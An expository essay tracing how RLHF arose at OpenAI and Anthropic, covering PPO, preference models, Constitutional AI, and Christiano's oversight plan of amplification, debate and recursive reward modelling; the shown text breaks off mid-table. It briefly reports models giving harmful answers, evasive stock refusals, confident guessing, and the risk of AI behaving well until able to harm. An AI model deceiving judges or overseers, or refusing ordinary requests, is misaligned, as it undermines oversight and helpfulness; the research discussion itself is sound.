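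The whole recipe was also inherited, but not only from OpenAI. As Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge, the KL penalty came from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it to fine-tune models of music and dialogue. Stiennon and colleagues trace their way of learning a reward to earlier work on ranking search results. Three of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper worked at DeepMind, and the group describes its algorithm as following the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014.

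The case is weakest on the origin of the idea. Christiano was writing about human evaluations before he joined OpenAI. In 2019 Florian Böhm and colleagues, working separately from OpenAI, learned a reward for summaries from human ratings and optimized it with reinforcement learning. They may have needed the history of their own field to think of this, because researchers had used reinforcement learning for years to improve the automatic scores of translation and summarization systems, and replacing the automatic score with a learned one is a short step. If that is path dependence, it came from research on language generation in general and would have influenced other laboratories as well.

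OpenAI could have missed a better method than the one it inherited, though this evidence doesn't settle whether the inherited method was a poor choice. Training the largest summarization model with PPO took about 320 GPU-days, or one GPU running for most of a year, and OpenAI also paid about 80 contractors. The obvious alternative was to spend a similar budget on high-quality demonstrations and run ordinary supervised fine-tuning on them. In 2020, OpenAI listed the lack of this comparison among the work's limitations and said it had not made the comparison because of the cost.

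## What Anthropic's founders carried over and what they tested first

In December 2020, within four months of its summarization paper, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research and a co-author of the paper, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". OpenAI said their new project would probably do more research and less product development. The project became Anthropic. *Anthropic*, Pasricha's organization chart for The Information, lists seven co-founders, all of whom left OpenAI in 2020. According to their LinkedIn profiles, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell followed in January and February 2021. Fortune (2023) said Amodei left to build a more trusted model, a goal that does not favour any particular training method.

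The split from OpenAI helps separate the explanations because Anthropic's founders could take what they knew and believed to a new company, but had to build its systems for training models themselves.

### Mostly scaling researchers

Few of the people who had developed RLHF at OpenAI left with Anthropic's founders. Of the eleven people in the table of authors above, only Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote Anthropic's early alignment papers. Askell is one of InstructGPT's twenty authors, for work she did at OpenAI. None of PPO's five authors was in that group of departures.

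The group was stronger in large language models. Amodei had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Brown was first author on the GPT-3 paper. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Henighan had worked on scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors fall as its size, data and computation grow. The founders told the Future of Life Institute that most of their employees had worked together before. They said the team was known for GPT-3 and scaling laws but had also done a lot of safety research.

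In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, Amodei later said the whole reason for scaling the models up was that they "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of." A colleague added that the safety team also wanted to forecast AI trends so that people would take it seriously, and Amodei agreed. By his account, the method came first, and the group built bigger models partly to have something good enough to use it on. Christiano's failed language prototype of 2017 fits this account well. But Amodei was speaking years later, and his account also makes work that greatly increased AI capabilities look like safety research, so "the whole reason" is probably too strong.

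### A prompt of fourteen conversations

Before turning to reinforcement learning, Anthropic tried about the simplest approach that could work. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) set out to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. They called human feedback complex and potentially costly, and wanted to keep it for goals they could not reach more easily another way. They trained seven language models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the last.

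Askell and colleagues first tried a prompt. Two of them wrote 14 conversations between a person and a polite, accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and did not tune the prompt to do well on any test. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet models given the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour. Contractors then chatted with two models at a time and picked the better answer, about 6,000 times in total. When the models had the prompt, contractors preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 200-million one 84 percent of the time, but preferred it to the 13-billion one only 55 percent of the time. Askell and colleagues doubted that the two largest models were so close, and blamed the contractors' limited training and their incentive to finish quickly. The same problems could affect any later result that relies on similar ratings.

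The prompt made small models worse on tests of Python programming and the two largest models better. An experiment on small models alone would have made the prompt look harmful.

A prompt of 4,600 words takes up space and computation on every request. To avoid this, the team introduced **context distillation**, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were there. If $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training, the loss is

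$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

They put the prompt before a passage and recorded the model's 50 most likely next tokens at each point, with their probabilities. They then trained a model to predict the same probabilities from the passage alone. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself has a different effect. If a model is given the numbers from 1 to 63, it predicts 64 next. If it is instead fine-tuned on that list, it becomes more likely to produce such lists, but it won't start a new text with 64. Context distillation aims to make the model predict what it would if the prompt were there.

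The distilled model worked nearly as well as the prompted one. Contractors chose it 46 percent of the time, at both 13 and 52 billion parameters. So by late 2021 Anthropic had a passable assistant made without human ratings, a reward model or reinforcement learning.

Askell and colleagues did not expect prompting to be enough. They worried that a prompt could only get a model to imitate a blend of what it had read. Such a model might imply that it could book a flight, because a helpful person in its training text could have.

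### Imitation and preference as judges

The same paper compared imitation learning, its name for supervised fine-tuning on good examples, with preference modelling, which is training a reward model. The comparison tested which kind of model is better at recognising better answers, not which method produces them.

Each item in the data had a good and a bad response. The preference model learned to give the good one a higher score, using the same kind of loss as InstructGPT's reward model. The imitation model trained only on the good responses. It has no score to give, so the team had it choose the response $y$ that it found more probable per token, comparing

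$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

for the two, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens.

Preference models did much better on three datasets where quality comes in degrees, including the summaries that OpenAI's contractors had compared, and their advantage tended to grow with model size. On six datasets where a response is either right or wrong, the two methods differed little. One of these used about 500,000 Python functions from public code. The team generated 100 attempts at each test function and checked whether the top-ranked attempt passed its tests. The two methods ranked the attempts about equally well.

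Askell and colleagues found the pattern intuitive. When quality comes in degrees, imitation requires either discarding all but the best examples or copying many mediocre ones, while a preference model learns from the whole range. This is a good argument for a learned reward, but the comparison somewhat favored the preference model, which was trained on the task being tested and saw both responses in each pair. A model can write excellent summaries and still assign a higher probability to a dull summary than to a good one.

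None of this favours reinforcement learning over other uses of a reward model, such as best-of-n. The team wrote that preference models can serve as filters but "can also be leveraged more powerfully" in RLHF. They did not test this claim. They also said they studied preference models partly to set expectations for how reinforcement learning would scale, so they evidently had reinforcement learning in mind before they had the preference model results.

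Anthropic was also already working to improve the learned reward. To get more out of scarce human comparisons, it first trained its preference models on about eight million ready-made ones: more and less popular answers on Stack Exchange and comments on Reddit, and Wikipedia pages before and after someone undid suspected vandalism. This helped large models especially, and it would have been useful with or without PPO.

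Anthropic tried simpler methods before reinforcement learning, but not the strongest of them, which was supervised fine-tuning on thousands of human-written answers, as in InstructGPT's first stage. The closest it came was using its 14 conversations.

### PPO, and one reason for it

Four months later, in April 2022, Anthropic described its first assistants trained with RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022). It applied reinforcement learning directly to context-distilled models, without first training them on human-written answers.

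Contractors talked to the models and chose between two answers at every turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful answer. The team kept the two kinds of data separate because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict as goals. A reward model trained on only one kind did worse than chance on the other. The team collected the comparisons in three batches.

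| Where the answers came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, replaced about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

Bai, Jones and colleagues say that their training followed the approach of OpenAI's summarization paper. The only reason they give for using PPO is "to stabilize RL training," and they report no trials of REINFORCE or any other algorithm. They did find that going over each batch two to four times usually made training more stable, and PPO's clip is meant to make such reuse safe. But in their main comparison across model sizes they went over each batch only once, and the clip has much less effect in that case.

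Anthropic's team carried over other details in the same way. They kept the KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty stayed below 0.1, and a score gap of 0.1 moves a person's predicted preference only from 50 to about 52.5 percent. They remarked that the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary." They also used the reward model's raw score as the reward, and said they had "no good reason" for this except that it was simple and earlier work, including OpenAI's, had done it. This is probably the plainest case of inheritance in these papers, since they suspected that punishing bad answers more heavily would work better. Keeping the defaults was still sensible for a team doing something for the first time, because it left them less to debug.

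The results were good, though the comparisons with simpler methods are rougher than one would like:

- **Best-of-n.** With an earlier context-distilled model, the team tried n = 1, 4, 16 and 64, and larger values gave better answers. The final RLHF models seemed "very roughly and heuristically" to match best-of-64 or beat it, but the two had different training data and settings.
- **Human writers.** Anthropic hired professional writers to compose ideal conversations. Contractors preferred the final helpful and harmless model's answers about 57 percent of the time. To avoid cherry-picking, the team generated 17 answers to each prompt and used the one that the reward model ranked in the middle. They cautioned that many of the writers' questions were easy.
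- **Prompting.** On Python problems, RLHF improved the largest code model a little. A prompt with a couple of coding examples improved it slightly more.

The comparison with the writers indirectly tests RLHF against the missing baseline, supervised fine-tuning. A model that imitated those writers perfectly would have tied with them, so RLHF did roughly as well as perfect imitation of good demonstrations would have, and perhaps a little better. Actual supervised fine-tuning would presumably have done worse than perfect imitation.

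The best-of-n result gives a reason for training that has little to do with answer quality, because a trained model that matches best-of-64 with a single answer avoids generating 63 others on every request. Anthropic had already run into the delay at n = 16, when contractors pointed out that the best-of-n models were slower to talk to and the company raised their pay. Bai, Jones and colleagues suggested, from the shape of their training curves, that reinforcement learning might change the model in much the same way as picking the best of several samples does, in which case its main advantage was faster answers.

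The team tested the weekly rounds most carefully. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the first batch, and another on the same number drawn equally from all three batches. They then ran RLHF against each with identical settings, and contractors clearly preferred the model trained with the mixture. So collecting comparisons on better, more recent answers does help. But a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling, so reinforcement learning was not the only way to get such answers.

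### What the supervised phase of Constitutional AI did alone

In December 2022 Anthropic replaced part of the human feedback. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a model to be harmless using 16 written principles instead of human labels of harm. The method has a supervised phase and a reinforcement learning phase, so we can see roughly what each contributed.

In the supervised phase, an assistant that RLHF had made helpful, but not harmless, answered prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. For example, when asked how to break into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then had it criticize and rewrite its answer four times, each time in light of a principle. They did this for about 183,000 prompts and fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful answers from the same assistant.

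The resulting model was more helpful and more harmless than the base model. It was also more harmless than the helpful-only RLHF assistant that had written all its training examples. But it was less helpful than both of Anthropic's earlier kinds of RLHF model, and more harmful than the kind trained on human feedback on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The supervised phase improved the model substantially, but it depended on the reinforcement learning that had trained the assistant that wrote its examples.

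In the second phase, the supervised model wrote pairs of answers, and another language model estimated which was less harmful according to a randomly chosen principle. A reward model learned from those estimates and from human comparisons for helpfulness, and the rest was ordinary RLHF with the settings from April. Contractors judged the final models significantly more harmless than both the supervised model and the earlier RLHF models. The final models also almost never evaded questions, whereas the April assistant had often refused sensitive ones with a stock phrase. Models trained for too long developed new stock phrases, and told people who asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for."

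The second phase produced a large gain, but it also added a reward model, new comparisons and almost a million prompts. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues did not try the obvious control of using the same reward model to pick the supervised model's best answers and then fine-tuning on those. They had designed the supervised phase mainly to shorten the reinforcement learning that followed, not as an alternative to it.

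Anthropic's team did drop one of its own methods, context distillation. It trained the RLHF models in this work directly from base models because it "didn't see much benefit" from context distillation compared with the much larger improvement from reinforcement learning. This is about the most direct evidence that results, as well as habit, kept Anthropic using reinforcement learning.

### Whether Anthropic counts as a second opinion

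Anthropic's choice weakens the explanation that labs used reinforcement learning because they already had the code for it. According to its April paper, Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse built the infrastructure for reinforcement learning and implemented PPO, while Amodei led the effort to build and test it and Brown led the engineering. Neither Jones nor Ndousse had written any of OpenAI's four human feedback papers. Anthropic had to repeat much of the engineering work OpenAI had already done, when it could have fine-tuned on filtered answers with the tools it already had. In December, its researchers noted that supervised methods were more accessible because they do not need an efficient implementation of reinforcement learning for large models.

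The papers do not say whether Jones and Ndousse worked from OpenAI's public Baselines code, the 2017 description of PPO or what colleagues remembered. They also do not say whether any other code came from OpenAI.

Practical skill only partly explains Anthropic's choice of RLHF. Bai, Jones and colleagues admitted that they did "not have much experience applying RL techniques to large generative models," that some of their runs had been unstable, and that people who knew the tricks could probably do better. This suggests that they did not pick PPO because they were expert in it. Amodei and Brown certainly knew that RLHF had worked before, and roughly how. Nobody in the group had comparable experience with filtered fine-tuning at scale, so RLHF was the safer choice for a new company even if the two methods were equally good.

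The two laboratories also stayed in touch. All three Anthropic papers thank Christiano, and the April paper thanks Jan Leike and Jeff Wu, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, for comments on a draft. In the 2023 argument over whether RLHF would have happened without Christiano's group, his critic refused to count Anthropic as a separate case because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The critic was right, since the two groups shared founders, a method and reviewers, which makes their agreement weak evidence of what an unconnected group would have chosen.

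Anthropic's experiments are stronger evidence than its agreement with OpenAI. The company tested whether preference models recognise quality better than imitation does, and whether fresh comparisons help. Either answer could have been no, so the results support using a learned reward and regularly collecting new data from people. Anthropic published no test that PPO could have failed, so its adoption of the algorithm adds almost no evidence beyond OpenAI's.

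## The case that human feedback was a planned step towards harder alignment methods

The researchers who started this work say they wanted to learn how to train AI systems on human judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect, because they expected to need this for harder methods of alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend). This reason has little to do with the code they already had or with test results. On this account, RLHF was worth building even if supervised fine-tuning could have produced an equally good assistant.

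Christiano gives the fullest version in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. His argument is roughly this:

1. The simplest plausible way to align an AI system is for people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, to judge its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences. The system then trains to produce actions that people rate highly.
2. Simple versions of this will run into trouble and may fail completely. Consequences are hard to judge, and a system could behave well until it was able to do serious harm, too quickly for anyone to stop it.
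3. Many of the proposed remedies still involve learning from expensive evaluations.
4. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought that training on such evaluations was impractical for more boring reasons. They therefore took little interest in the deeper problems.
5. So somebody should build the basic version first, which would make the remedies possible to try and give people a reason to work on them.

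He added that people learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it. A working system would also help the field decide what to study, because much of the earlier alignment research was necessary only if learning from human evaluations took far too much data.

### Records from before OpenAI

This plan is better documented than the early plan to use language models, which is known mostly from Christiano's memory. *Supervising AI Growth* (Davey, 2016) reported most of it while Christiano was still a doctoral student at Berkeley. Under the plan, evaluators would study only a machine's most informative decisions, such as the first time a phone interrupts a call with a calendar alert. Once machines knew more than their evaluators, a less capable system would help people evaluate a more capable one, which would then help with the next.

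Christiano's early post *Efficient feedback* goes further. It is undated but most likely predates the 2017 experiments, because he wrote in it that existing techniques were probably not good enough yet. He imagined a question-answering system whose answers people rate, and a second model that learns to predict the ratings and is then used to train the system. He also considered asking people to compare answers. Comparisons would stay usable as the answers improved, while absolute scores would need constant adjustment. This is most of the InstructGPT recipe, though the post doesn't specify a reinforcement learning algorithm.

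The people who held this plan also led the work, at OpenAI or later at Anthropic. In 2018 Irving, Christiano, Leike and Amodei each co-wrote at least one paper about what should come after the basic method.

### Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling

**Iterated amplification** is a training method for hard questions that a person cannot answer but can split into easier ones. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), copies of the current model answer the easier questions, and the person combines the results. The model is then trained to give the combined answer by itself, which makes its copies more useful in the next round. If $X_k$ is the model after $k$ rounds and $\text{Amplify}^H(X_k)$ is the person $H$ working with copies of it, each round trains $X_{k+1}$ to match $\text{Amplify}^H(X_k)$.

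*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed **debate**, in which two models answer a question and argue in turns, and a person picks the winner. For example, asked where to go on vacation, one model says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. In effect, it is RLHF with an opponent. Each model is trained to win, with the verdict as its reward, and a model trained to predict human verdicts would judge most of the debates because human time is expensive.

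**Recursive reward modelling** builds on RLHF most directly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of training a model to write a fantasy novel, which a person would have to read in full before grading. Leike and colleagues would first use human feedback to train simpler assistants that summarize the plot, check the spelling and follow the characters. These assistants help the person grade novels, and the resulting model can help to evaluate something harder. They assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it, and describe their method as iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of supervised learning or imitation.

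### Which parts of RLHF the plan required

| Method | Learned reward | Fresh samples from the model | PPO | Test in the 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | optional | yes, as help with the parts of a question | not required | supervised learning, with a program in place of the person |
| Debate | yes, to save human time | yes, from models arguing with each other | not required | tree search, with an image classifier as judge |
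| Recursive reward modelling | yes | yes | not required | none |

The last column counts against the claim that nobody could try the harder methods until RLHF worked. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. Amplification learned them almost as quickly as ordinary supervised learning from the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, amplification used about twice as much computation per question.

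Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 percent of the time when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. The debaters were not trained, but searched through possible moves as a chess program does. Both experiments were published before OpenAI's first RLHF paper on language.

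But neither experiment involved human judgment. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei said that theirs did not show whether people can break down interesting real tasks. Debating real questions would require training a language model on people's verdicts, which is close to RLHF. Recursive reward modelling requires it by definition. The claim is weakest for amplification. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger says that the version that only imitates the amplified person is probably the most straightforward, and that version has no reward model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei suspected that many important applications would learn a reward and maximise it. But in his 2023 essay, Christiano names debate and recursive reward modelling as the proposals that build directly on RLHF, and leaves out amplification.

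The plan did not require PPO. Leike and colleagues considered it an advantage of reward modelling that researchers could plug in a more capable reinforcement learning agent whenever one appeared, so they meant the algorithm to be replaceable. Filtered fine-tuning would arguably also have met the first premise of Christiano's argument, since it too trains a model to produce what people rate highly. The plan is a good explanation for why the group wanted a reward learned from people, but a much weaker one for why they optimized that reward as they did.

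### Whether human feedback really seemed impractical

The evidence for what other researchers thought before 2017 is mainly Christiano's own account. The idea was not new. He told TIME that a community of researchers, especially in robotics, was already working on how to learn reward functions for tasks that are hard to specify. The doubt was about cost, which was reasonable, since even *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 backflip paper he co-wrote, called using human feedback directly as the reward "prohibitively expensive".

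A learned reward model removed this objection for simple tasks. With it, Christiano and colleagues trained their agents using human feedback on about 0.1 percent of the agents' interactions with the game or simulator. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) pointed out that cooking a meal or sending emails would take more feedback and could be expensive, and Amodei said further research could reduce the amount of supervision. InstructGPT's reward model eventually needed so few rankings that a company could easily afford them. So the fourth premise identified a real obstacle, and the experiments removed it with the reward model, which would have saved the same human labour if the group had used it for best-of-n.

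### The harder methods came late

Christiano had hoped to have an amplification prototype with language models by about the end of 2018, but he later said his timelines for this and for the first RLHF language project were about 2.5 times too optimistic. By the time he left OpenAI, his team had begun work on simple settings where people needed AI help with parts of a task.

He made a larger error about how big the models had to be. In the comments under his essay, he wrote that he had expected debate and decomposition to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He was "off by about 2 orders of magnitude," so the models had to be about a hundred times larger. He called this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work. Most of the follow-up methods did not work well with GPT-3, so his group could have waited for somebody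 else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches suited to smaller models.

The error undermines the plan as a justification for RLHF, because the main benefit of having RLHF early was an early start on whatever came next. The plan can still explain the choice, since people act on what they believe at the time. The researchers' later careers also suggest that the plan was sincere. A group that had used debate as a pretext for RLHF could have dropped it once RLHF succeeded, but Irving was still repairing the theory of debate in 2023. The 2018 version assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real debater could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced versions that need only a polynomial number of steps and also work for systems that behave partly at random.

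Debate is still a research programme eight years after it was proposed, while human feedback, which was supposed to prepare for it, is in products used by hundreds of millions of people. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) both build on the 2018 proposal. Irving and colleagues had themselves worried that judges might believe whatever they want to hear, and, judging by its title, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) is about a similar problem.

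### A principled plan or a convenient one

That outcome makes some people suspicious. One commenter under Christiano's essay found it weird that researchers had developed both GPT and RLHF as alignment strategies when both turned out to be so useful for making AI more capable. The commenter added that it is easier to make progress by avoiding the core problems of alignment and producing pretty graphs that justify one's job. Christiano replied that the history was wrong, because Google researchers invented the transformer for ordinary language processing and Radford's work on GPT had no connection with alignment. He also rejected the description of his motives and called the claim about which problems are "core" totally unjustified.

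His essay answers two related objections. The first is that RLHF hides a model's faults and so discourages people from fixing them properly. He replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that without it people would cover up the same faults with many other hacks. The second is that the whole approach is hopeless and that work on RLHF, its first step, obscures this. He conceded that this would be a powerful argument if true, but he thought that most of the expected failures begin only beyond human-level ability, and that existing arguments cannot justify putting the chance of deceptive AI at 90 percent rather than 50. He never presented RLHF as the solution, and in a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that it does not address most of the reasons people worry about alignment.

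The records from before 2017 make it hard to believe that the group invented the plan afterwards to justify a convenient method. It is harder to answer the milder criticism that reinforcement learning had already shaped the plan. In his January 2017 slides, *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) said the aim was to produce aligned versions of "whatever AI systems actually work." His worked example was reinforcement learning, and one slide has a joke line of code that imports it from a library called "capabilities." He told TIME that the team picked domains for the first OpenAI project where deep reinforcement learning worked very well.

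Leike's path was similar. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he said that DeepMind's successes with Atari games and Go had convinced him that deep reinforcement learning was promising and that he should work on it. He described most of what a person does with a mouse and keyboard as a reinforcement learning problem without a clear reward.

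By 2020 the systems that worked best were language models that had learned by predicting text. Christiano's slides had called alignment a different problem for each kind of AI, so the plan allowed for a method based on prediction. Some of his commenters wanted to keep the model a pure predictor and steer it with carefully chosen prompts. He replied that people would do this if it were an effective way to get things done, but that it probably wasn't, and that he saw no clear argument that it was safer. He gave this considered answer in 2023, four years after the group had simply applied the 2017 approach to a new kind of model.

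### Whether a plan can be path dependence

Following a plan is different from sticking with a method because of past investment, since a plan is based on expected future benefits. In the made-up example from earlier, a group with no history picks method Q because it nets 3, while method P nets 2. If the group believes that each P project also brings later methods closer, and values that at 2, P nets 4 and the group picks it from the start.

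Suppose that after two projects the group learns that the later methods are much further away, so this extra benefit is worth only 0.5. A new group would switch to Q, since P would net 2.5. For the old group, P now costs 6 and nets 4.5, so it carries on. It started P because of its plan, and its experience now makes P worth continuing even though part of the original reason has gone. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, although the bigger models that eventually made RLHF useful in products also gave the group a new reason to continue.

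The plan, along with the cost, may explain why nobody hurried to compare RLHF with the best supervised alternative. People who mainly wanted to learn how to train on human evaluations would have had no reason to stop if supervised fine-tuning had worked equally well, so the comparison was worth less to them than to someone who only wanted a good assistant.

The people who held this plan happened to work at OpenAI. If Christiano, Irving and perhaps one or two others had taken other jobs, OpenAI would still have had PPO and GPT-2, but perhaps nobody who wanted to combine them with human judgments as early as 2019. This is path dependence in David's sense, even if RLHF was the best method available.

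## The case in principle that reinforcement learning beats imitation

About five months after ChatGPT came out, the language researcher Yoav Goldberg (2023) wrote in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that he had wondered why reinforcement learning should work better than imitating human answers, and he gave three reasons. If they hold, OpenAI and Anthropic could have expected reinforcement learning to work better before running any experiment. But Goldberg counts any method that uses an external score as reinforcement learning, which would include filtered fine-tuning. He could therefore be right about imitation even if PPO has no advantage over filtered fine-tuning.

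### Many good answers, one example

SFT trains a model towards the exact words of a demonstration. If a person's explanation of the moon landing starts with "In 1969", training takes probability away from "Three astronauts", which could start an equally good answer. Goldberg calls this the most intuitive argument against imitation but doesn't find it very convincing, because supervised learning works well in practice. Different people also start their answers differently, so over many demonstrations the model learns to spread its probability across different openings.

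In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues argued more specifically that the loss treats important and unimportant errors alike. If a model gives the writer's next word a probability of 0.2, the loss is $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.6$ whether the other 0.8 is on a synonym or on a false date. A reward model can learn that the synonym is harmless and the false date isn't. This supports using a learned reward, but not reinforcement learning in particular, because best-of-n sampling would use that reward just as well.

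### Learning from mistakes

Demonstrations show a model what to do but not what to avoid. Goldberg's second argument, from learning theory, is that a careless teacher can leave out the examples that would correct a wrong rule. Suppose every demonstration is short because the writers happened to get easy questions. The demonstrations then fit two rules equally well: always be brief, or fit the length to the question. If the model writes a brief answer to a hard question, a low score shows that the first rule is wrong. This requires scoring the model's own attempts, because the teacher doesn't know in advance which wrong rule the model has learned.

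A method can use negative examples without reinforcement learning, though. In a May 2023 comment on Goldberg's essay, a reader asked whether a supervised loss on people's preferences would work instead. DPO, published that year, uses such a loss.

Stiennon and colleagues gave another reason to train on the model's own text. During SFT the model always continues text a person wrote, but in use it continues its own, including any slips. If each token has a 1 percent chance of a slip, a 100-token answer has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one. SFT gives the model little practice at recovering from slips, and on-policy data provides that practice.

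### A question the model cannot answer

Goldberg considers his third argument the most important and credits it to a lecture Schulman gave at Berkeley in April 2023. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Schulman's two examples. A labeler answers "Sci-Fi" when asked the genre of *Star Wars*, and "Solo" when asked the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. Suppose the base model's training text covered the genre but not the spin-off.

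SFT trains the model to give both answers. The first teaches it to report information it already has. The model may memorise the title in the second, which does no harm, but if it generalises, it learns to give a title confidently even when it lacks the information. The labeler cannot prevent this without knowing what information the model has. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model imitates a larger one's answers, because the larger model has more information.

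Under reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives rewards, which in this made-up example are $+1$ for a right answer, $0$ for "I don't know" and $-2$ for a wrong answer.

| | Genre of *Star Wars* | Han Solo film |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model's guess is right | 95% | 10% |
| Average reward for guessing | $0.95 - 0.10 = 0.85$ | $0.10 - 1.80 = -1.70$ |
| Reward for "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
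| What imitating the labeler teaches | answer | answer |
| What the reward teaches | answer | say "I don't know" |

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer gets a penalty of $c$, and declining to answer earns 0. If the model is right with probability $p$, guessing has a positive expected reward when $p - c(1-p) > 0$, or $p > c/(1+c)$. With $c = 2$, the threshold is two thirds. Whoever assigns the rewards has to know whether an answer is right but doesn't need to know anything about the model, because the model's own success rate determines whether guessing is rewarded on average.

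Imitation is still useful. A model that never says "I don't know" can't earn a reward for it, so Goldberg suggests teaching the phrase with some SFT first. In Schulman's similar division, imitation teaches the model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so.

The result depends on the rewards. If a wrong answer scores 0, guessing the film's title scores 0.10 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so reinforcement learning teaches the model to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation mostly reward guessing in this way. In a talk about the paper, co-author Vempala proposed giving wrong answers a negative score and expressions of uncertainty zero.

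RLHF as the laboratories practised it infers these rewards from comparisons instead of setting them directly. Schulman admitted that a reward model trained on rankings gives no good signal of how much better one answer is than another. Suppose 95 percent of labelers prefer a right answer to "I don't know", and 95 percent prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. InstructGPT's formula turns each preference into a score gap of about 2.9, so the model should guess whenever it is more than 50 percent sure, whether the question is about a film or the dose of a drug. The problem gets worse if labelers can't check the answer and prefer a confident one to an admission of ignorance. Schulman said that RLHF relies on "what's convincing, what sounds right."

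Goldberg wrote that this argument "provably holds". The argument identifies a real flaw in imitation, but it doesn't prove that RLHF fixes it. One commenter pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT tests, the PPO models made things up more often than the SFT models. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model.

### How a model can beat its teachers

Suppose the people who write demonstrations produce a good answer 60 percent of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly will too. If someone who can recognise a good answer picks the best of four from the model, the result is good $1 - 0.4^4 = 97$ percent of the time, though nobody involved needs to be able to write good answers that reliably. Real judges make mistakes, so the actual gain is smaller, but it can still make a model better than the people it learned from.

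*WebGPT* argued in 2021 that training on demonstrations alone doesn't directly optimize the quality of answers and is unlikely to lead far beyond human performance. Its best model's answers beat the demonstrators' 56 percent of the time, which the team took as a sign that human feedback was essential. But the team also noted that an imitator can beat its teachers by being less noisy. If each writer makes different slips, the most probable answer may contain none of them. Stiennon and colleagues relied on something like this when they had all their models, including the supervised ones, always choose the most probable next token, because it gave better results than more random sampling.

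Imitation isn't strictly limited to human-level performance, but judgments are a more dependable way to exceed it. Using them doesn't require reinforcement learning. Picking the best of four outputs, for example, is best-of-n sampling, and WebGPT's best model used best-of-n on top of supervised fine-tuning.

### Covering every answer or concentrating on a few

A more mathematical argument concerns the direction of the KL divergence. If $p$ is the distribution of human answers, SFT minimises the **forward KL**,

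$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)},$$

which penalises the model heavily for giving a low probability to anything people often write. The RLHF objective uses the opposite direction. For a single prompt, it rearranges to

$$J = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}) + \text{constant}, \qquad \pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

This **reverse KL** averages over the model's own answers. It penalises the model heavily for giving answers that are rare in the target $\pi^{*}$, and only lightly for leaving good answers out.

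Using the same target for both measures isolates the effect of direction. Suppose there are two good ways to explain the moon landing, but mixing them makes a bad explanation. One imperfect model covers both explanations but often mixes them, while another nearly always gives the first.

| | First explanation | Second explanation | Muddle | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | – | – |
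| Model that covers both | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
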